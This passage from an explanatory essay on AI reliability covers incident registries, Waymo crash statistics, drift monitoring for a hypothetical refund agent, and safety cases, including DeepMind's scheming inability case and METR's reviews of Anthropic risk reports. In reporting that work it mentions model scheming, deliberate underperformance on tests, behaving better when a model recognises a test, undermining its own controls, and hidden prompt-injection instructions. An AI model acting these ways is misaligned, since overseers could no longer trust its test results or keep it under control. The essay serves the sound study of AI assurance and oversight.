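| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of all records. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 31% without any agent becoming safer.

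Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. However, only 7 of the 83 records about assistants describe attacks or accidents in real use, compared with 33 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. The rest describe flaws and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, so these records can't show how much autonomy adds to the risk.

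The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the data that a tool returns. A team that relied only on these tests would never test for the kind of failure in the table's second row, where an agent does damage by itself.

### California's disengagement reports

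California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, and the reports come with mileage. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. For each company, they modelled the number in month *t* as

expected disengagements = miles driven × e^(*α* + *βt*)

Here *α* sets the company's starting rate and *β* is the slope, or how fast the rate changes. A slope of −0.021 means about 2.1% fewer disengagements per mile each month.

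The actual numbers will scatter around the expected ones. Under a Poisson model, the usual choice for counts of independent events, the variance equals the expected number, so a month with nine expected disengagements would typically be off by about three. Real months can vary more than this, for example because the cars drove harder routes or a single fault caused several disengagements. Pan and colleagues measured the excess with

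*φ* = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected, divided by the degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of values fitted. If the Poisson model is right, *φ* should be about 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error of Waymo's slope by √2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope | Corrected standard error | 95% range for the monthly change |
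|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Before the correction, its slope was 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the conventional threshold of 1.96, so it looked like a probable improvement. After the correction, it was 1.3 standard errors below zero, which could easily be chance. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear. If Cruise's trend had continued for a year, its rate would have fallen by 58%.

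These results are historical. A disengagement often means that a test driver took over, not that the car crashed, so the rate depends partly on how cautious the drivers are. The rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that the driver did not interrupt. The correction widens the margin of error but doesn't explain the extra variation. A company could still improve its rate just by moving its tests to easier roads.

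### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo's current record has no test drivers and counts actual crashes. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo puts the number of crashes with a reported injury at 82% below what human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. These are the injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
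|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. The gap between the two is largest in San Francisco because the benchmark there is so high, even though Waymo's cars crash slightly more often there than in Phoenix. The benchmark therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the crash reports.

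Waymo's researchers build it from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where the cars operate, excluding freeways. They then adjust for where the cars drive within those counties. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3.2. If the driverless cars do 75% of their driving in the centre, they should be compared with a human rate of 6.5. This is the same weighting by operational profile that the shop would apply to its disputed requests. The researchers could not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

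They also raise the injury benchmark because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. But the comparison for crashes in which an airbag opened has no such adjustment, and the reduction there is 82% too. That comparison also helps answer the objection that Waymo's cars sometimes drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure, because airbags open whether or not the car is empty.

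Researchers at Waymo published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, most recently with data on 56.7 million miles. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Driverless-car companies report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This was certainly or possibly true of only 22% of the crashes. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

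The two studies differ widely in San Francisco, where the IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's figure of 90% covers only injury crashes and includes more recent years, so both can be correct, but the size of Waymo's advantage in that city depends on the crashes counted and the benchmark used. The gap is even wider in Austin, where the IIHS found a rate slightly above the human one, but on very few miles, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Electrek.

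People also disagree about which humans to compare with. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a driverless car could beat it without beating a sober person in a new car. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims and included a separate comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo says there are no suitable mileage data for sober drivers alone. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurance association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

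### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would have led to about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would be only borderline evidence of a lower death rate.

The nearest available measure combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer such crashes, which works out to about 3, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Even allowing for chance in such a small number, the reduction would be at least 85%. The true count could be somewhat higher, because Waymo counts a crash in this category only once it has the police report.

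Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about deaths caused by human mistakes, but it can't cover deaths that a software fault might cause, since human drivers don't have such faults.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

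In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

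None of these events affects the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles, and a car that enters a closure without hitting anything has not crashed. Regulators still called the cars an "imminent hazard", but they defined failure differently and considered different conditions, so both descriptions can be accurate.

The closures also illustrate a common-cause failure. If one human driver misreads a sign, the next will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a sign, the others may too. Such a fault can stay hidden for millions of miles and then cause many failures in one week, when a road crew sets out its cones in an unusual way. Faults in shared software or equipment also lead to recalls because they rarely affect just one car.

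Shared faults can also make the margins of error too narrow. Waymo calculates its margins with a Poisson model, which assumes that crashes are independent. If injury crashes had twice the variance that model predicts, as Waymo's disengagements once did, the margin around its injury rate would grow from about 15% to 21%. The reduction would still be at least about 78%, so the conclusion about past crashes would still hold.

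That conclusion is less safe to apply to the next software release, because Waymo pools data from all its releases. It reported an 82% reduction after 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026) and again after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). If the injury rate had doubled during the 51 million miles between those reports, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. A 25% increase in the injury rate would have changed it by less than one percentage point. Separate figures for each release would show such changes sooner, but with wider margins of error.

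### Reporting, repair and reliability growth

Engineers can at least remove a shared fault from every car with a single repair. They organise such repairs through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Someone records each failure and its circumstances, an analyst looks for the cause, and the engineers change something and then check whether that kind of failure has become rarer.

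Suppose the refund agent issues a refund for a parcel that turns out to contain an empty box. The record should include the model version, the prompt, the tool calls and the amount. The analyst finds that the agent treated the courier's scan as proof of a return. The engineers make the payment software wait until the warehouse has opened the parcel, and the shop reruns its old tests to check whether the change has broken anything else. Pan and colleagues count any such change as a repair, including retraining, a new policy or narrower permissions.

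The last step, checking whether a repair worked, is difficult. Suppose the agent took 12 harmful actions in the month before a repair and 5 in the month after, with the same number of requests. If the repair did nothing, a split at least this uneven would occur 14% of the time. The shop is also more likely to make repairs after an unusually bad month, and the following month would probably have been better even without the repair.

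Over a longer period, the shop can fit a reliability growth model. In one common version, the expected number of failures after *n* requests is

*M*(*n*) = *a* × *n*^*b*

If *b* is below 1, failures are getting rarer, and the current failure rate is *b* × *M*(*n*) / *n*. Suppose the agent has taken 10 harmful actions after 100,000 requests and 20 after 400,000. Then *b* is 0.5. The average rate so far is 5 in 100,000, but the current rate is 2.5 in 100,000. On this curve, the agent's failure rate would fall to the shop's limit of 1 in 100,000 after 2.5 million requests, or 250 days, by which time it would have taken 30 more harmful actions. The forecast assumes that the shop keeps finding and repairing faults at the same pace and that its customers don't change. A new model could bring new faults and make the old curve irrelevant.

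The loop works only for failures that somebody notices. A customer who gets too little money will complain, but a thief who gets too much won't, so a shop that relied on complaints would gradually stop the agent from underpaying but not from overpaying.

### Monitoring for drift

Conditions can change between repairs, and engineers call a gradual change of this kind drift. They monitor several signals, because each detects a different sort of change:

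| Signal | Likely cause | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requests differ from earlier ones | New customers, products or frauds | A new policy that makes old answers wrong |
| More errors on a fixed set of known cases | A changed model, prompt or document | New kinds of request |
| Staff overrule the agent more often | Worse decisions, or stricter staff | Mistakes that the staff also miss |
| More tool errors or longer runs | Changes in connected software | Wrong data that look normal |

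To compare requests, the software turns each text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then checks whether recent lists differ from older ones. Suppose the shop cuts the return period from thirty days to fourteen. Customers still write the same kinds of request, so this monitor raises no alert while the agent keeps approving returns on day 20. The fixed cases would catch the mistake only if someone had updated their expected answers.

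Repeated checking creates false alarms. If the shop ran an ordinary test at the 5% level every day, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. Sequential tests set their thresholds to account for repeated checks. They can still give wrong results if consecutive requests resemble each other, as they do after a sale, and Pan and colleagues warn that methods that ignore this dependence fail. The threshold also has to reflect how much harm a false alarm does compared with a late one.

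Drift monitoring works well for common events. If the staff normally overrule 2% of decisions, or 200 a day, a rise to 2.5% would usually stand out within a day or two. Harmful actions are too rare for this. Suppose the shop raises an alarm whenever there are three or more harmful actions in ten days. An agent exactly at the limit would set it off by chance about three times a year. If the rate of harm tripled, the alarm would have only a 58% chance of going off in any ten-day period. The shop therefore has to rely on common events for early warning and hope that the rate of harm changes when their rates do.

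A monitor can also act before a payment leaves the shop. Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to more severe risks. The mildest is extra logging, the next is a pause or a request for human confirmation, and the strongest is blocking the action or isolating the system. The shop should track how many harmful actions the monitor stops in time, how many it misses and how much work its false alarms create.

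### Language models and agents in use

No public record comparable to Waymo's exists for AI agents. Pan and colleagues found no repository that links agents' failures in real use to the amount of use, the software version and the tools involved. They took their disengagement data from a collection that also includes laboratory tests of an image classifier and simulations of a car's vision system, but nothing on agents.

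Public reports are also poor evidence about safeguards. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not show whether a control worked. People seldom publish accounts of failed attacks, so even complete records would make safeguards look worse than they are.

Companies that run AI agents should find it easy to count how much the agents are used, since their software can log every request and tool call. A shop, for example, can know that its agent handled 300,000 requests last month, but finding all the harmful actions among them is harder. Outsiders know neither the number of requests nor the number of harmful actions. If one vendor's agent appears in ten incident reports and another's in none, the first may fail more often, or it may have a hundred times as many users.

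## Can a safety case turn the evidence into a justified decision?

The shop could have a list of hazards, a test run with no failures, a proof about its payment software and a plan for monitoring. Its manager still has to decide whether the agent may pay real customers. In a safety case, the shop explains why this evidence, taken together, shows that the agent is acceptably safe for a stated use.

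Safety cases began in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in the nuclear industry to 1965. They spread to oil and gas after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and British regulations have required them for offshore installations since 1992. Regulators who use safety cases set a goal and leave the operator to show how a particular plant meets it. The usual British goal is to make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator may stop reducing a risk only when the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The operator must also keep the case up to date from the first design until the plant closes.

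### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the agent never pays twice for one order". Evidence is a result that bears on the claim, such as a report of 200 tests in which engineers interrupted a payment. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the argument might be that every refund carries a key that identifies the order, so the payment system can recognise a repeat. Once the shop writes this down, a reader can see that the claim also depends on the bank's software checking the key.

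Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. One notation is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Another, Goal Structuring Notation, uses the terms "goals" for claims, "strategies" for reasoning steps and "solutions" for evidence, and has extra symbols for context and assumptions. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

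The refund agent's case could start from this claim: "Until the model, the prompt or the refund policy next changes, the agent will take a harmful action on fewer than 1 in 100,000 English-language requests for orders under 500 dollars." The argument is that the agent stayed within the limit in a test, that the test resembled real use, and that the shop will notice if the resemblance ends. This takes at least six smaller claims:

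| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The list of harmful actions covers the serious harms | Hazard analyses, incident reports | Analysts can't list what nobody has thought of |
| 2. The payment software enforces the 100-dollar cap and allows one refund per order | Proof and tests | The order database may contain a wrong price |
| 3. The agent took no harmful action that the judge could detect | 320,000 independent test requests | The agent may have recognised the test |
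| 4. The judge catches about 95% of harmful actions | It caught 190 of 200 staged ones | Real ones may look different |
| **5. Real requests resemble the test requests (weakest link)** | Last year's requests | Thieves will adapt to the agent |
| 6. The shop will notice a change in time | Drift monitoring, regular checks by staff | Harmful actions are too rare to show a trend |

Claims 3 and 4 together give an upper bound of about 0.99 harmful actions per 100,000 requests, just below the limit. If forged letters became twice as common as in the test, the bound would double and the top claim would no longer follow, even though nobody had found a fault in the agent.

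More testing would not help much with claim 5, because the shop can't sample next year's fraud attempts. The shop could change the decision instead. For the first three months, the agent might pay only when the warehouse has opened the parcel and found the goods, and pass every other request to the staff. A thief with a new story about a lost parcel would then reach a person. The agent would handle fewer requests, but the shop could defend the claim.

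People who review a case look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt it. A defeater can contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence or break the reasoning that links them. For example, if last year's records leave out customers who gave up halfway, the evidence for claim 5 is weaker than it looks. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, with its severity, its assumptions and the reason someone raised or dismissed it. The reason matters most for dismissed doubts, because a later reviewer can check whether it still holds. The same paper warns of superficial doubts that only inflate confidence in the case.

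### Cases for machine learning components and driverless cars

In 2021 Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It takes engineers through six stages, and each stage produces evidence and a part of the argument. Suppose the shop trains an image classifier to spot forged letters, which come with 1 request in 1,000:

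| Stage | What engineers do | The forgery detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the whole system needs from the component | Forged letters may cause harm on at most 1 in 200,000 requests |
| 2. Requirements | Turn this into measurable performance and robustness | Miss at most 1 forgery in 200, even in blurred or tilted photographs |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Letters from every courier, with forgeries of each known kind |
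| 4. Learning | Train the model, test it internally and record the choices | Reasons for the chosen model and alarm threshold |
| 5. Verification | Test on data that the developers did not use | 600 new forgeries, none missed |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the component and watch how it behaves in the whole system | Letters in unfamiliar formats go to the staff |

The figures in the first two stages allow for the worst case, in which the agent pays on every forgery the detector misses. If the detector fails at stage 5, the engineers return to an earlier stage and need fresh forgeries for the next attempt.

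The shop can work through all six stages for a detector it trains itself. It can't do so for the language model behind the agent, because it did not choose the training data or see the training. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that customers could build on a safety case for the model as a component, but the developers of the most advanced models do not offer one. So the shop has to rely on its own tests and the ordinary software around the model.

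UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers driverless vehicles as complete products. The developer has to write a safety case and have someone independent assess it. The standard contains long lists of topics that the developer must cover or justify leaving out, which protects against forgetting a known hazard. But it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test distance, so two developers could both comply even if their vehicles carried very different levels of risk.

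The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that test individual claims after release. If a developer claims that its cars keep 1.5 metres away from cyclists, every closer pass counts against the claim, even if nobody gets hurt. The shop could check claim 4 in the same way by mixing ten staged wrongful payments into each week's work. A judge that still caught 95% of them would miss three or more in only about 1 week in 87, so three misses in one week would be a good reason to reopen the safety case.

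Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described the company's approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). Its top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in the car's architecture (a sensor fails), in its behaviour (every part works but the car drives badly) and in its operation as a service (a passenger leaves a door open). The cars that entered a closed construction zone in 2026 seem to belong to the behavioural group. Waymo published the structure of its argument but not all the supporting evidence, so outsiders have to rely largely on the crash record to judge whether it succeeds.

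### How confidence in the parts becomes confidence in the whole

Suppose the shop divides its six claims into ten, is 95% confident in each, and needs all ten for the argument to work. If the claims are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If the shop can't assume independence, it can add up the doubts. In the worst case the doubts never overlap, so each claim is false in a different 5% of the possible situations, and the guaranteed confidence is only

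1 − (10 × 0.05) = 50%

In the best case, all ten claims are true or false together, and confidence stays at 95%. The 60% is the confidence that all ten claims are true, not the probability that the agent meets its limit. If one claim were false, the agent might still meet its limit, but the shop would no longer have shown that it does.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both calculations to a fragment of a case about cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven components, and each needed a confidence of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in a component that requires a judgement about the future. The shop's fifth claim requires such a judgement, because it depends on how thieves will behave, and nobody could justifiably be 99.3% sure of that.

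A safety case could be stronger if several different arguments supported the same claim, so that the claim would stand if any one of them was sound. This helps less if the arguments share a weakness. Suppose the shop estimated the judge's catch rate from payments its staff had staged, then checked the estimate by having the same staff read a sample of real cases. A kind of fraud that the staff don't recognise would undermine both arguments, because they would neither stage it nor spot it in the sample.

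The shop could also make a weaker claim with more confidence. It might be much surer that harmful actions occur in at most 1 in 20,000 requests than in at most 1 in 100,000. The weaker limit would allow an average of one harmful action every two days. If each were a wrongful payment under the 100-dollar cap, the loss would average at most 50 dollars a day. A manager might accept this, although the same rate would be alarming if the harm were the disclosure of customers' addresses.

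The calculations come from Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. Engineers first check that the conclusion follows from the claims and that the evidence is strong enough for each claim. They then search for defeaters and resolve them. They use numbers only in the last step, when they assess the remaining doubts. This order prevents a high average from hiding a gap that invalidates the argument. If claim 5 is false, the argument about forged letters fails, however confident the engineers are in the payment software.

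To produce the numbers, Barrett and colleagues suggest a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability, see each other's reasons and revise. In their version, the experts are language models. Anyone could repeat the procedure, which is an advantage over asking a few engineers. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, so close agreement between them could make the estimate seem more reliable than it is. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can also manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

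### Cases for general-purpose models

Buhl, Sett and colleagues applied the idea to the most advanced general-purpose models in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic that year, and its researchers have published sketches and templates, including the cyberattack case above. The top claim in that case is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two other claims support it, that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

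In an inability argument like this one, developers claim that the model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, whatever it might be inclined to do. This works best for weak models. As models improve, developers need to argue that the models would not use their abilities to do harm, which is much harder to test. Feakins and colleagues also found a gap in the template's structure, which links the claim about new kinds of attack directly to evidence without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

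In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The reasoning has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it would need situational awareness, a basic grasp of what it is and where it is running.
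2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

If both steps are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with both steps and with the wording of the conclusion. Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months.

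The safety case's wording was too vague. It did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. It also did not specify whether "the model" included memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a research team or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. An argument that is sound for use by a research team might not be sound for use across the company.

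The first step depends partly on the idea that people under normal supervision can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers answered with two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks without any stealth. These examples weaken the first step even though they were mistakes and DeepMind's case concerns deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur who can pass off one harmful change as a mistake may not need much stealth either.

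For the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did poorly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in actual use, because it might have underperformed on purpose or might do better with tools and accumulated context. They declined to publish numbers because their estimates were subjective and the tests overlapped. Two of them did this exercise and found that it made them examine the evidence closely, but that its results were not directly useful.

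The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a release decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or only as research. They had little contact with DeepMind, and some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. They praised the case as unusually explicit and regarded its gaps as typical of the field. Their finding about wording may be the most useful, since a company can easily fix the wording and no later evidence can make up for an unclear claim.

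### Risk reports and what METR found in them

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which serve many of the purposes of a safety case without the formal notation. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it with one review by its own staff and another by METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons.

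Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its assessment of misalignment, the problem of models with harmful goals or tendencies, into eight claims. The third is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Four kinds of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers designed to go wrong, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. The report judges that each kind of evidence alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

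That is a reasonable way to build confidence if the supports are independent. If each of the four had a 30% chance of being mistaken, independent supports would all be mistaken less than 1% of the time, but a shared cause of error could raise this to 30%. One possible shared cause is evaluation awareness, in which models recognise tests and behave better in them. It could distort the results for both current and earlier models. The report lists it among its limitations.

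METR (2026) had already raised this problem in March, in its review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR also admitted that its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence that doesn't yet exist when a safety case has to justify a release.

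In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model, or a weaker one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate the work. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

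So the developer was probably right about the risk, but its case was still inadequate. A manager who looked only at the conclusion could not have told whether the case was sound. This matters because the same weak survey could support the same conclusion about the next model and be wrong. METR and Anthropic agreed less fully the next time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again considered the catastrophic risk low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

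### Assessors inside the companies

A reviewer can check only the evidence that the developer shares. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot with several developers, none of which had the right to approve its publication. Even so, METR stated that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

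Evaluators' access widened in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also wants evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company they assess.

The first results showed a limit of this arrangement. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore learn what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't follow the argument themselves and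 have to take much of it on trust.

METR has used four criteria to judge such redactions: their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affects the conclusions. The answers can change from one report to the next. METR (2025) found the redactions in the 2025 pilot report justified on balance.

OpenAI began a similar scheme in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI sets the scope of their access, but has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions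 and limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### The case against safety cases

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI developers use the name and leave out most of the method. Developers typically finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found no problem serious enough to prevent it. An aircraft maker also runs tests, such as firing birds into an engine, but bases its case on decisions made throughout the design process. The researchers who recommended safety cases for AI cited their long use in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this reason fails if developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

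They have a point, but records of the development process are weaker evidence for a learned model. Engineers can calculate how a thicker fan blade will withstand a bird, but nobody can calculate how a change in the training data will alter a language model's behaviour. Developers therefore still need tests to show what careful decisions during training achieved. Feakins and colleagues include a sample case with arguments about development, release and later monitoring. It illustrates the structure they want but does not test whether that structure would reveal faults that developers now miss.

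An older criticism is that a safety case invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Leveson has argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to show that it is safe usually succeed.

The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway and had treated the case as paperwork, which led to what engineers call "paper safety".

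Defenders reply that the Nimrod shows what a bad safety case looks like. Haddon-Cave's inquiry recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", to focus their writers on what could go wrong, although Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later rejected that idea. Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters part of the method. The reviewers of the DeepMind case went further and wrote three counter-cases, each a structured argument that the original was inadequate. They objected to its use of the test results in one, its reliance on human oversight in another, and its lack of evidence about DeepMind's processes and organisation in the third.

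That review is encouraging evidence that outsiders can find serious faults, though their being new to the case may have helped as much as the method did. It also covers only one safety case, and the reviewers chose one that its authors had made unusually easy to inspect. Safety engineers have little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents in the industries that use them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a more practical doubt in a 2025 post, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. A high-assurance case would have to show that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Greenblatt expected that companies would not develop the necessary methods in time, and would not stop on their own without them. The results so far fit this prediction fairly well. Barrett, Fox and colleagues could not see how to reach high confidence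 even for seven components. One round of review of the DeepMind case took about four person-months, a long time for companies that release several models a year.

Greenblatt also worried that safety cases would harm people's judgement, and preferred that developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see no conflict, because engineers in established industries use the safety case to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Much depends on whether a company may publish an unfavourable answer. If the shop's manager will accept only "the agent is safe", the staff have a motive to argue for it. If the manager instead asks how large the risk is and which claim is weakest, the same evidence can support a smaller release or a delay. Anthropic's "very low but not fully negligible" is closer to an estimate of the risk than to a claim of safety, and METR could dispute it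 step by step.

The person who signs the safety case also has to understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that we can no longer assume this, because companies work under time pressure and AI can now write a coherent case that nobody has thought through. They propose that decision-makers show they understand the case by explaining it, reasoning with it, predicting from it, challenging it and revising it. For example, the shop could ask its manager what would happen to the upper bound if forged letters became twice as common. The researchers wrote such tests for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tried them on anyone.

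## Is the discipline still immature?

People who call AI reliability an immature discipline usually have in mind its lack of established standards, inspections and failure records. A manager can buy a steam boiler without following the designer's reasoning because the boiler meets a published code that engineers have revised after many accidents, an inspector examines it, and an insurer knows roughly how often such boilers fail. A manager who uses an AI agent to handle refunds has no such code, inspector or record to rely on.

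### What mature disciplines have

In *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software* (1990), Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, examined older branches of engineering to see what software engineering might become. She thinks such disciplines develop in stages. At first, gifted people work by intuition, and knowledge spreads slowly. As demand grows, skilled craftsmen follow established procedures and sell what they make. The problems they run into prompt scientific work, and eventually educated professionals use the resulting theory to design new things.

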